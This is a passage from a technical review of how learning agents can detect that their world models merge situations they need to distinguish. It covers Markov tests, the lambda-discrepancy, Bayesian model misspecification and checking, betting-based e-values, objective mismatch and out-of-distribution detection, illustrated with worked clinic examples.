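Something similar happens in the clinic when patients return. If the clinic gives A to ten patients ten times each, the 100 outcomes provide only about as much information on the average cure rate as 19 patients treated once each. A standard error calculated as if the 100 outcomes were independent would be less than half the correct size. An agent that ignores this may split cells over chance differences.

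Starre and colleagues solve part of the problem with a bound for martingale differences, which are errors that may depend on earlier outcomes as long as their expected value is zero given those outcomes. This bound is weaker and needs roughly four times as many samples to reach the same certainty. They use it to prove that an agent can learn accurate average transition probabilities for each cell, and to extend the guarantees of R-MAX, a standard learning algorithm, to agents that see only cells. The averages depend on which states in the cell the agent visited, so a model can get them right while still merging states that need different actions.

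### Finding where to split from a plan that fails

The method of Jiang and colleagues also requires someone, such as an expert who lists the relevant features, to supply the finer abstraction. It can be extended to successively finer abstractions, but it can't identify a distinction that none of them contains.

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a method for verifying hardware and software, generates its own distinctions. Clarke and colleagues introduced it in 2000. Engineers use it when they want to know whether a system can ever reach a forbidden state but the system is too large to search in full. They start with a coarse model that allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. If no path in the coarse model leads to a forbidden state, the real system is safe.

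If there is such a path, the program retraces it in the detailed system. If the detailed system can follow the whole path, the engineers have found a real fault. Otherwise, the path breaks off at a cell that merges states the path can reach with others from which it could have continued. The program splits that cell to separate the two groups and searches again.

The same procedure works for plans. Suppose a robot's model treats a room as one cell and proposes a route in through the north door and out through the south door. A detailed map shows a wall across the middle of the room, so the robot can reach the northern half but not the south door. The program then splits the cell along the wall. It can ignore the room's other details because none of them blocked the plan.

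An agent whose only model is the coarse one has no detailed system to search, although it can try the plan in the world if failure wouldn't do too much harm. The original method also considers only whether a sequence of events is possible, not how likely it is. In the clinic, "give A, and the patient recovers" is possible for both carriers and non-carriers, so retracing it would reveal no error and the method would not split the cell.

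### Testing whether the past matters at all

Another approach tests whether the agent's states are Markov without first proposing a particular split. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020) do this with two predictors in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*. The forward predictor estimates the next state from the current state and action. The backward predictor estimates the previous state and action from the same information. If the current state is Markov, the forward predictor's errors should be unrelated to the backward predictor's errors. The test multiplies the two errors and checks whether the products average to zero.

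In the clinic, both predictors forecast a 72.5% chance of a cure because the agent's state has no information about the patient. The error is 0.275 for a cure and −0.725 for a failure. If each patient takes A twice, the product of the two errors averages 0.092. In the second clinic, where the gene doesn't matter, it averages zero.

Real states may have many continuous variables related in complicated ways. The full test therefore applies many random wave-shaped functions to the data, compares observations across several time gaps, and uses the largest average product. A simulation determines how large this maximum would be by chance. Shi and colleagues use machine learning for both predictors and show that in the Markov case the average product is still zero if only one of them is exactly right. A poor predictor is therefore less likely to be mistaken for a missing distinction.

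The test can also estimate how much history the agent needs. The agent first tests its current state alone, then adds the previous observation and action, and keeps adding earlier ones until the test no longer rejects the Markov property. If the test still rejects it after a long history is included, the agent should use methods designed for hidden states. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends such tests for deciding which kind of method to use.

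Shi and colleagues first tried the procedure on simulated diabetes patients whose blood glucose depended on the previous four hours. They simulated groups of 10, 15 or 20 patients over eight weeks and repeated the experiment 500 times. The test wrongly rejected a sufficient history about as often as its significance level allowed, and detected an insufficient history more often in larger groups.

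They then applied it to real records of six people with type 1 diabetes, which included hourly data on glucose, meals, exercise and insulin. The first four *p*-values were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068, so at a 1% significance level the procedure chose a four-hour history. To check this choice, they learned insulin policies from three patients and estimated the policies' value on the other three, for every way of dividing the six. A four-hour history had the best estimated value, −52.6, compared with −54.9 for eight hours and −90.8 for one hour. These values are estimated from past records because nobody was treated according to the policies, and six patients are too few to establish whether four hours is better than eight.

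Another experiment used a standard puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and the agent hears the correct door 70% of the time. At the 10% significance level, the test detected that something was hidden more than 50% of the time in almost all cases. With the tiger's location added to the state, the rate of false alarms stayed near the expected level.

The proof assumes that the agent chooses its actions by a fixed rule based on its current state, so it doesn't apply to an agent that changes its policy as it learns. The test may also fail to reject only because there is too little data, and the procedure will then choose too short a history.

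*Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a low return doesn't show why an agent performs badly, and proposes a score based on whether history improves predictions. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* (2026) develops tests that accumulate evidence as data arrive. One of them checks the common assumption that rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. In the paper's experiments, evidence against false linear models grew steadily until the test rejected them. This test takes the states as given, so it doesn't check whether they merge situations the agent needs to distinguish.

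A Markov test doesn't measure aliasing regret. With one visit per patient, the clinic's states pass because there is no history to improve the forecast, yet the agent loses ten cures per hundred patients. In the variant where A cures 70% of carriers, A is still the better drug for every patient, but the states would eventually fail the test if patients made repeat visits, because 86% recover after a first cure and 80% after a first failure.

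### Comparing two estimates of value

Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, propose a test that uses only value estimates, which most learning agents already calculate. The test compares two ways of estimating the value of an observation. Monte Carlo estimation averages the returns that actually followed the observation. One-step temporal-difference learning adds the next reward to the discounted value estimate for the next observation. Only the temporal-difference method assumes that observations are Markov. A parameter λ sets the mix of the two methods, with 0 for one-step temporal-difference learning and 1 for Monte Carlo. The λ-discrepancy is the size of the difference between the Q-values at two settings of λ.

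The main example is a T-shaped maze. The agent starts on a blue or red square, walks along a corridor, and turns up or down at a junction. The reward is up if the first square was blue and down if it was red, but the agent sees only the color of its current square. Suppose it goes up two-thirds of the time. Monte Carlo estimation gives it a 2/3 chance of success from a blue start and a 1/3 chance from a red start. The one-step method gives 1/2 for both, because both starts lead to the same corridor. The difference between the two methods' estimates shows that the corridor merges situations with different futures.

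If the agent went up exactly half the time, both methods would give 1/2 and the discrepancy would be zero. Allen and colleagues prove that, for two different settings of λ, if any policy has a nonzero discrepancy, then almost all policies do. The exceptions form a set of measure zero, so a randomly chosen policy has zero probability of being one. The proof uses the fact that the discrepancy is an analytic function of the policy, which is a strong form of smoothness. Unless an analytic function is zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set of measure zero.

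The theorem doesn't guarantee that the discrepancy is large enough to measure. If the agent in the maze went up 51% of the time, the two estimates for a blue start would differ by only 0.01. The agent would need over 20,000 blue starts before this gap reached three standard errors.

The discrepancy can also be zero for every policy even when observations are not Markov. In an environment called Parity Check, the agent sees two colors in succession and then has to go up or down. Up is correct if the colors belong to the same family, such as red and pink, and down is correct otherwise. Neither color alone indicates which way to go, and the average return after every observation is zero under any policy, so both value estimates are zero everywhere.

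Allen and colleagues solved this by adding a small amount of memory. A randomly chosen rule for updating one bit of memory almost always breaks the symmetry and produces a discrepancy. They then adjusted the memory to reduce the discrepancy, and policies that used it earned more reward than policies without memory, which did no better than random choice. Parity Check would also be difficult for McCallum's methods, since the previous color alone doesn't predict the return. U-Tree would need a fringe at least two levels deep to find the combination that does.

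The clinic can have the same problem. Suppose each patient visits twice and the agent observes only which visit it is. Both methods give the same values under every policy, because the average patient is the same at both visits. But the agent could cure almost six more patients per hundred at the second visit by remembering how the first one ended.

The discrepancy becomes visible when the agent remembers the outcome of the first visit but not the drug. Suppose the agent chooses the first drug by tossing a coin, and at the second visit gives A after a cure and B after a failure. For patients who started on A, Monte Carlo estimation gives a 78% chance of a cure at the second visit, and the one-step method gives 74%. The one-step estimate is lower because it merges patients whom A cured with patients whom B cured, and the patients whom B cured include more carriers.

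A nonzero discrepancy doesn't prove that the agent is losing reward. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) gives an example based on the tiger puzzle in which two observations have true values of 9 and 0 when γ = 0.9, but the one-step method gives 4.5 for both. The merging makes the value estimates wrong, but the best policy that uses only the latest observation is still as good as the best policy that uses the full history.

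Stable estimates don't prove that a world model is adequate either. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) calculates exactly where learning settles when different states produce the same observation, while earlier work mostly gave upper bounds. It also cites a 2002 example by Perkins and Pendrith in which an agent whose learning never settled performed better than one whose learning did.

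Allen and colleagues tested the λ-discrepancy on four larger tasks: Battleship, a version of PacMan with short-range sensors, and two sizes of a task in which a rover samples rocks. They trained agents with recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from step to step, and added the discrepancy to the quantity that training minimizes. Agents trained this way learned faster and achieved better final results in all four tasks. In the larger rock-sampling task, agents trained without the discrepancy quickly learned to leave at once for a small reward and never improved.

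These results show that the discrepancy helps agents learn what to remember, but they don't show how reliably it indicates that an agent's states are too coarse. Value estimates are inaccurate early in training, so the two estimates can differ even when no information is missing. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) notes that researchers have tested most methods only on simple kinds of merging, such as hiding a feature or adding random noise. Its own tasks cover more kinds of missing information, and it confirms that memory improves performance in each of them. The harder cases it describes include objects that block the view and opponents with unknown intentions.

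## The view that a model should be judged by its predictions

Most of the tests in the previous section check for distinctions that affect the agent's rewards, so changing the objective can overturn their results. A clinic that started counting side effects as well as cures would have to retest its model. Statisticians usually check a model against data without considering how it will be used. If the model correctly predicts everything the agent can observe, the agent can plan with it for any objective that depends on those observations. This generality is useful in practice because, according to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), fitting a model closely to the data from one task is often acceptable for that task but becomes a problem when the environment changes.

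This approach also needs only forecasts and outcomes, so the agent doesn't have to calculate aliasing regret. But it can miss a model that is too coarse, as in the clinic with one visit per patient, where the forecasts are still correct. The approach is more useful where merging leaves some trace in the data.

### What an agent learns when every candidate is wrong

An agent that learns by Bayes' rule starts with a prior, which gives each candidate model a probability. It multiplies each prior probability by the probability that the candidate gave to the data, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. These new probabilities are the posterior. If one candidate is true, the posterior normally concentrates on it as data accumulate. If none is true, it normally concentrates on the candidates with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. For a true distribution *P* and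 a candidate *Q*, the divergence is

D(*P*‖*Q*) = Σₓ *P*(*x*) ln(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)).

This is how much more log probability *P* assigns than *Q*, on average, to data drawn from *P*. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The candidate with the smallest divergence is the Kullback-Leibler projection of the true distribution onto the set of candidates.

Suppose the clinic's agent knows that drug B cures 60% of patients but considers only two cure rates for drug A, 55% and 95%. A's true average cure rate is 72.5%. The divergence is 0.065 for the 55% candidate and 0.273 for the 95% candidate, so each patient who takes A raises the log odds in favor of 55% by an average of 0.208. After 500 patients, those odds usually exceed a trillion to one. The agent then gives everyone B and cures 60% of them. The 95% candidate is further from the truth, but it correctly ranks A above B, so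 an agent using it would have cured 72.5%.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that the posterior may end up confined to a set of several candidates but keep shifting among them. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin but considers only two possible chances of heads, 40% and 60%. The two are equally far from the truth, and each toss changes the odds between them by a factor of 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, the odds exceed 100 billion to one more than half the time. They are equally likely to favor either candidate, and later tosses will eventually reverse them.

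In 1982, the econometrician Halbert White found that under the same conditions the maximum likelihood estimate still converges to a well-defined limit, but the standard significance tests become invalid. Kleijn and van der Vaart extended the Bayesian result to much larger sets of candidates in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006), and gave conditions that determine how fast the posterior concentrates.

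The agent's stated uncertainty can also be wrong. As Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, the posterior narrows around the closest candidate, but its width no longer matches the estimate's actual error, and more data generally doesn't help. Suppose each of the clinic's patients takes A ten times and the agent treats all outcomes as independent. Its estimate approaches 72.5%, but its 95% intervals contain that figure only about 61% of the time, whether it has a thousand patients or a million.

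### Why comparing candidates is not enough

The agent that was sure A cured 55% of patients could have found its mistake by counting recoveries. If it were right, about 275 of 500 patients would recover, with a standard deviation of about 11, but about 362 do. Bayes' rule doesn't reveal the mistake because it only compares candidates with each other. Even if the data are very improbable under every candidate, rescaling removes the common factor and the posterior still adds up to one.

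Statisticians use terms from Bernardo and Smith's 1994 textbook to describe how a set of candidate models relates to the true process. As *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) explains them, a problem is M-closed if the true process is among the candidates, even though nobody knows which one it is. It is M-open if the true process is not among them and nobody can specify it, because it is too complex or they lack the time or expertise. It is M-complete if someone can describe the true process but has left it out of the set. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) notes that researchers don't entirely agree on the last two definitions. An agent smaller than its world is never in the M-closed case when it models the whole world, but it may be when it models a narrow set of records, such as one visit per patient.

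This makes the posterior hard to interpret. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes the apparent contradiction in assigning probabilities to models known to be false. One answer is to report an absolute measure of fit alongside the relative one, as *Comparing and weighting imperfect models using D-probabilities* (2016) does. In one of its simulations, the larger of two models had a relative probability of 1, while both models had absolute scores close to zero.

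An agent might also want to know whether any model in its set could do well. Müller, Luo and Barber (2025), in *Are all models wrong?*, study this question for any loss the user chooses, so their results apply to decisions as well as forecasts. Estimating the loss of one fitted model is easy if the agent holds back some data, but finding a lower limit on the loss of every model in the set is harder. If no model in the set fits the agent's *n* records perfectly, the agent can get a lower limit by multiplying the smallest average loss on those records by α, where α is the highest chance of error it will accept. But if the set is so flexible that it could perfectly fit far more than *n*² records, no method is much better than guessing. For example, with 1,000 records and a set that can perfectly fit ten million, a method with an error rate of at most 5% has at most a 10% chance of showing that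 the best model has any loss.

The clinic's model is simple enough for this method to work, but we can't tell from the result whether the model is too coarse. Any policy that ignores the gene leaves at least 27.5% of patients ill, and with enough records the method can show that this loss is above zero. It would give the same result in the second clinic, where no finer model would help.

### Checking one model against the data

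An absolute check compares a model with the data, without using a rival model. Suppose half of an agent's measurements come from a normal distribution with mean −2 and variance 1, written N(−2, 1), and half from N(2, 1). The agent doesn't record which group each measurement came from, so it fits a single normal distribution, N(0, 5).

| | Data | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | 5 | 5 |
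| Kurtosis | 1.72 | 3 |
| Share within 1 of zero | 16% | 35% |

Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It equals 3 for every normal distribution. In this mixture, the average fourth power is 2⁴ + 6 × 2² + 3 = 43, so the kurtosis is 43/25 = 1.72.

In 1980, George Box proposed comparing data with the predictions a model makes before it is fitted. Donald Rubin described a version for fitted models, the posterior predictive check, in 1984. Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, extended it to measures of misfit that depend on the model's parameters as well as the data. *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks*, in the documentation for the statistical programming language Stan, describes the procedure. The agent simulates new data sets from the fitted model,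 calculates a statistic for each, and compares the results with the same statistic for the real data. With 200 measurements from the mixture, the simulated means and variances would match the real ones, but the simulated kurtosis would fall between about 2.5 and 3.6 nine times out of ten, so a real value near 1.72 would stand out.

Whether the model passes therefore depends on the statistic, and which statistic matters depends on the decision. If the agent has to guess the next measurement and loses the square of its error, the expected loss from any guess depends only on the mean and variance, so N(0, 5) works as well as the true distribution. But suppose someone offers the agent a bet that costs 25 cents and pays a dollar if the next measurement is within 1 of zero. The model predicts an average profit of about 9 cents, but the agent would lose about 9 cents on average.

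*Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference* (2026) says that the ability of these checks to detect misspecification depends on the statistics the user chooses. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) warns that passing them is not enough to validate a model, and that a failure may come from inaccurate inference or from a bad simulator. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (2025) treats the check as an assessment of whether a model is useful, because the model is already known not to be strictly correct. The same reasoning applies to an agent whose model has to leave things out.

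Fitting and checking a model on the same data makes the check more lenient. The agent chose a variance of 5 to match its data, so it learns little when the simulated variances also match. In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (Gelman, 2014), Greenland objected that the resulting *p*-values are not calibrated. Gelman replied that each one is the probability that simulated data would be more extreme than the real data. Gelman prefers graphs to *p*-values and asks whether the goal is to reject models at a fixed rate or to explore how they fail. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026) avoids using data twice by comparing the model's predictions with a separate data set.

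A failed check doesn't tell the agent how to repair its model, which *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) lists as a drawback. Covington and Miller (2025), in *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks*, try to locate the fault. They rewrite every random part of a model as a number that would be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 if the model were right, then test different groups of these numbers. With N(0, 5), fewer than a third as many of the numbers for the measurements would fall near 0.5 as expected. This suggests that the agent may have merged two groups, although a single group could also have a distribution with two peaks. A cure is a yes-or-no outcome, so its distribution can't show this pattern, and the clinic needs repeat visits to find a similar clue.

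White's information matrix test leaves less for the user to choose. It compares two measures of how much information an observation provides about the parameters. The first is the curvature of the log-likelihood, which shows how sharply the fit worsens away from the best parameter values. The second is the variance of the log-likelihood's slope across observations. The two are equal if the model is correct, so a difference means the model is misspecified. For the mean of N(0, 5), both measures are 0.2. For its variance, the curvature measure is 0.02 and the slope measure is 0.0072, so the test detects the problem even if the user doesn't think to check kurtosis.

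In the clinic with one visit per patient, both measures give 5.02 for A's cure rate, and the model passes. If each patient takes A twice and the agent treats the pair of outcomes as one record, the curvature gives 10.0 and the slope gives 14.7. The difference reveals the same dependence between visits that the Markov tests in the previous section check for.

The test can be unreliable for models with many parameters because the number of comparisons grows quickly. A model with 20 parameters needs 210 comparisons. In *Generalized Information Matrix Tests for Detecting Model Misspecification* (2016), Golden, Henley and colleagues report that this unreliability kept most researchers from using the test outside linear regression. They developed versions that combine the comparisons into fewer numbers. In simulations of logistic regression, all of their tests worked well in larger samples, and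 those with fewer comparisons generally worked better.

### Betting against the model

An agent that repeats an ordinary 5% test after every patient will eventually reject even a true model. E-values allow it to keep checking. An e-value is a statistic that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the model is true. One example is the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each outcome at odds that would be fair if the model were right.

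Suppose A has failed once for a patient who is about to take it again. The clinic's model predicts a 72.5% chance of a cure, but the gambler knows the chance is 39%. If the gambler bets accordingly, a second failure multiplies the money by 0.61/0.275, or about 2.2, and a cure multiplies it by 0.39/0.725, or about 0.54. With similar bets after successful first courses, the gambler would typically reach $20 after about 30 patients. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if the model is true, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The agent can therefore check the total after each patient and reject the model as soon as the total reaches $20.

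A real gambler would have to learn the cure rates while betting, which takes longer. The choice of bets also limits what the test can find. A gambler who bets only on first visits can't expect to make money, because the clinic's model forecasts those visits correctly.

### Reducing the weight of the data

Even when the set contains a useful candidate, Bayes' rule can take a very long time to find it. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) showed this in simulations in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. Their learner chose among linear models with up to 50 input variables, of which only four mattered, each with a coefficient of 0.1. Each data point was equally likely to be an informative one with random noise or an "easy" one where all inputs and the outcome were exactly zero. All the models were wrong because they assumed the same amount of noise everywhere, but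 the closest one had the right four inputs and coefficients and correctly predicted its own average squared error.

The learner favored models with far too many inputs, predicted badly, and underestimated its errors. It recovered only with very large samples, and needed even more data when the maximum number of inputs was 100. The same method performed very well in comparison runs without easy points, where the noise assumption was true.

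The cause is the way a Bayesian forecast averages over many models. The average can assign higher probability to the data than any single model in the set while making worse predictions by squared error. Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is a tempered posterior:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

The exponent η, or learning rate, sets how much the data count. A value of 1 gives the standard posterior, and a value of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. The SafeBayes algorithm tries values from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the records in order and calculates the expected loss from predicting the next record with one model drawn at random from the current posterior. It then chooses the value with the smallest total loss. Predicting with one model at a time removes the advantage of averaging, which had hidden the problem.

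In a related example with polynomials and 100 data points, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4. In the main experiment, it needed about twice as many records as it did with a correct model, which is reasonable when half the records are nearly uninformative. Grünwald and van Ommen admit they chose a particularly nasty example, and say further study is needed to tell whether real data cause similar trouble.

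Tempering can't add a candidate that the model lacks. In the clinic with only 55% and 95% as candidates, an η of 0.4 would reduce the expected log odds after 500 patients from 104 to 42, which still means odds of more than a trillion to one in favor of 55%. Jewson adds that a single η generally can't correct the uncertainty about every parameter at once.

*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) instead looks for weights on the candidates that make their combined forecast good. In one example, the candidates are normal distributions with variance 1 and different means. Given the mixture data above, Bayes' rule would concentrate the weight on a mean of 0, even though the measurements cluster around −2 and 2. Putting half the weight on a mean of −2 and half on a mean of 2 would match the distribution of the data exactly.

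### When the right model changes

The merged groups can also change in size. Kummerfeld and Danks (2013), in *Model Change and Methodological Virtues in Scientific Inference*, give the example of penicillin, which used to reduce staph infections reliably. A model with a single variable for staph merges resistant and nonresistant bacteria. As resistant strains spread, penicillin's effect in that model shrank, although its effect on each type of bacteria stayed the same.

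They define two properties that a learning method should have. A method is consistent if its estimate converges to the right model when that model never changes. It is diligent if, after a change, it has some chance of finding the new model within a number of observations that doesn't depend on how much old data it has. They prove that no statistical estimator can be both, except when the new data would have been impossible under the old model. As old data accumulate, a consistent method must need more new data to change its estimate, because any short run of new data could also have come from the old model by chance.

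Suppose the share of carriers in the clinic rises from 25% to 60%, so that A cures only 48% of patients and B becomes the better single treatment. An agent that averages all its records of A would need about 1,040 new patients to notice if it had 1,000 old records, and over a million if it had a million. An agent that averages only its last 100 records would switch after about 50 new patients. But if nothing had changed, that agent would switch to B by mistake once every several thousand patients.

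The agent could avoid the conflict by adding the missing variable to its model, but Kummerfeld and Danks point out that it would first have to work out which variable is missing and collect data on it. Their example is the cod fishery off Newfoundland, where scientists estimated the number of fish from how much fishermen caught for a given effort. This worked well from 1962 to 1974. Then better technology, greater knowledge of the area and the crowding of the remaining cod into dense pockets changed the relationship between the catch and the stock. Two scientific surveys contradicted the model, but the scientists averaged the surveys with the old estimates. They still greatly overestimated the stock, and the fishery collapsed in 1992.

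### Better predictions can lead to worse decisions

Training usually aims to make a world model more accurate, but the agent's goal is to earn reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents with more accurate models earn more reward. They trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. Agents tended to earn more reward when their models assigned higher likelihood to data from expert runs. The researchers found no clear relationship when they measured likelihood on data covering the whole range of states.

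They then took a cart model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for small changes that would reduce the reward without reducing the model's likelihood on test data. They adjusted only the last layer, which held about 1% of the parameters. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly. This shows that a standard accuracy test can miss such models, though not how often training produces them, because the changes were a deliberate attack. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys later work and reports that accuracy often doesn't correlate with the quality of the chosen actions.

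Robots provide more recent examples. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) tested models that predict touch on a task where a robot plugs in an HDMI cable:

| Model | Similarity of predicted to real touch | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Genie Envisioner | 0.456 | 0% |
| Vidar | 0.278 | 70% |

A third model, Wan 2.2, had the best predictions and succeeded every time, so accuracy is still relevant. According to the benchmark, success depends on details such as the timing of contact, which an average over whole frames can miss. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, likewise calls visual plausibility a weak proxy for usefulness in control.

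Another survey, *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), proposes measuring how much better a robot performs when it plans with a world model than when a similar policy acts directly on its observations. It finds that no current benchmark makes the full comparison for each ability. A model can also be useful for choosing among policies. *ProWorld* (2026) compares world models' predicted success rates with those of real robots over 12 combinations of policy and task. The correlation was 0.95 for its own model, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two others. Training on failed attempts reduced the *ProWorld* model's tendency to overrate bad policies. This comparison still tests predictions, but it tests them on the quantity the agent uses to decide.

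*Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) shows that a method with larger prediction errors can lead to better decisions when the assumed model is wrong. In simulated transportation problems, the paper's method consistently had larger prediction errors than two competitors. All three led to about equally good decisions when the assumed linear model was correct. When the true relationship was nonlinear, the paper's method led to the best decisions, and its lead grew as the misspecification worsened.

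### Tests can reject a model that is good enough

An accuracy test can also reject a model whose errors don't affect the decision. Suppose the clinic's model predicts that A cures 72% of patients, when the true average is 72.5%. With 100,000 patients, the gap is about 3.5 standard errors, so an ordinary test would reject the model, even though this error couldn't lead the agent to choose the wrong drug. Every practical model is slightly wrong, so a large enough data set will usually lead to a rejection if the test can detect the kind of error the model has.

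A tolerant test instead checks whether the data could have come from any distribution within a chosen distance of the model. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (2025) shows how, in several standard settings, allowing more error reduces the test's power to detect a model that exceeds the allowed error. An equivalence test starts by assuming that the model is outside the tolerance, and passes it only if the data show that it is within. In *Testing equivalence to binary generalized linear models with application to logistic regression* (2026), a model of survey data from Fiji failed because none of the tests could establish that it was close enough. An agent with little data would therefore fail most equivalence tests but pass most ordinary ones.

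Either kind of test needs a tolerance. *Estimation in moderately misspecified models* (2026) derives one by calculating how wrong a simple model can be before a more flexible one gives better estimates. This tolerance doesn't depend on which quantity the user wants to estimate, so it suits someone whose objectives may change. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) instead studies decision rules that still work when the model is wrong. This is closer to limiting optimization, which a later section discusses.

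The clinic can work out how much forecast error to tolerate from its choice between two drugs. With B at 60%, a forecast of 72.5% for A can be up to 12.5 points too high before B becomes the better drug. The test should apply this tolerance separately to each group of patients that the agent can distinguish, because the forecast is correct on average and an overall test would miss errors within groups. Among patients for whom A has failed once, the forecast is about 33 points too high, so it would fail the test. A harmless error of half a point would pass. However, the tolerance would have to change whenever the clinic's objective changed.

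## The view that the agent should watch for unfamiliar inputs

An agent can test a forecast only once it knows the outcome, so it may have to act on a bad forecast before it finds the error. Watching for unfamiliar inputs can warn it before it acts. On this view, training data shape a model only in the situations they cover, so far from those situations the model's output depends largely on accidents of training, and the agent has little reason to trust it. The agent can measure how far a new input is from its training data without knowing what its model omits or how the action will turn out.

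Researchers call this out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa et al., 2018) describes a simple version that goes back at least to Bishop (1994). The agent estimates the probability density of its training inputs and makes no prediction when a new input falls where that density is too low.

### Scores and thresholds

A detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. The simplest score is a classifier's confidence, which is the largest probability it assigns to any class. The classifier's last layer produces a number for each class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If the numbers for cat, dog and truck are 4, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 94%, 5% and 2%, so the confidence is 94%. The detector treats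 low confidence as a sign of an unfamiliar input.

Other detectors estimate the probability density of the input itself, or use a network's features, the numbers its inner layers calculate from the input. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far an input's features are from the nearest class average, relative to how much the features normally vary. Another is the distance to the nearest training examples.

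An ensemble detector trains several copies of a network from different random starting points and measures how much their predictions differ. Training should make the copies agree near the data but not necessarily elsewhere. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that this measure of disagreement does not explicitly compare a new input with the training inputs.

Conformal prediction is a standard way to choose the threshold. The agent sets aside some familiar inputs, say 99, sorts their scores from most to least familiar, and puts the threshold at the 95th. If later familiar inputs come from the same distribution, at most 5% of them will cause false alarms on average. The procedure uses no unfamiliar inputs, so it doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, stress that calibration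 alone guarantees neither detection nor physical safety.

Suppose the clinic measures a blood marker whose level follows a normal distribution. New patients then arrive from an island where the average level is two standard deviations higher. If the agent flags any level above the 95th percentile of its usual patients, it misses 36% of the islanders.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector scores a random unfamiliar input as more unusual than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. For the islanders, it is 92%. A detector can therefore have a high AUROC and still miss many unfamiliar inputs at a practical threshold. Many papers also report FPR@95, usually the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar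 ones. Some benchmarks swap familiar and unfamiliar inputs in this definition.

Neither number reflects how rare unfamiliar inputs are. If one patient in a thousand came from the island, only about one alarm in 80 would be for an islander.

### What detectors achieve on benchmarks

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested softmax confidence on images, text and speech, and the method became the standard baseline. The confidence of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a data set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, distinguished those photographs from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. A classifier of handwritten digits was misleadingly confident on random noise, averaging 91%, but it was usually more confident on real digits, so the AUROC was still 90%. Detection was much harder when the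 unfamiliar data resembled the training data. The confidence of a model that labeled parts of speech in newspaper text distinguished that text from weblogs with an AUROC of only 61%.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reports a method that cut the share of unfamiliar images missed from 34.7% to 4.3% while still accepting 95% of familiar ones.

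Nalisnick and colleagues found that density, which seemed a more principled score, could be higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. They trained Glow, a generative model that calculates exact densities, on CIFAR-10 and measured the results in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464, and photographs of house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the house numbers' log density was about 3,300 bits higher on average. Two other kinds of generative model also gave the house numbers higher densities. A Glow model trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 images lower densities.

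Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result partly to differences in how much the two sets of images vary. For example, in a standard normal distribution with 1,000 dimensions, nearly all samples lie about 32 units from the center. An input at the center would therefore be extremely unusual, yet its density would be about e⁵⁰⁰ times that of a typical sample.

Results from 2026 still depend heavily on how different the unfamiliar images are. *AOE* (2026) reports the softmax baseline's performance on OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tests a newer detector that uses a model pretrained on images and text.

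| Detector | Familiar images | AUROC, similar images | AUROC, very different images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence (*AOE*) | CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Softmax confidence (*AOE*) | CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| Images and text (*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*) | CIFAR-100 | 84.2% | 99.97% (digits) |
| Images and text (*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*) | ImageNet | 84.2% | 96.7% (textures) |

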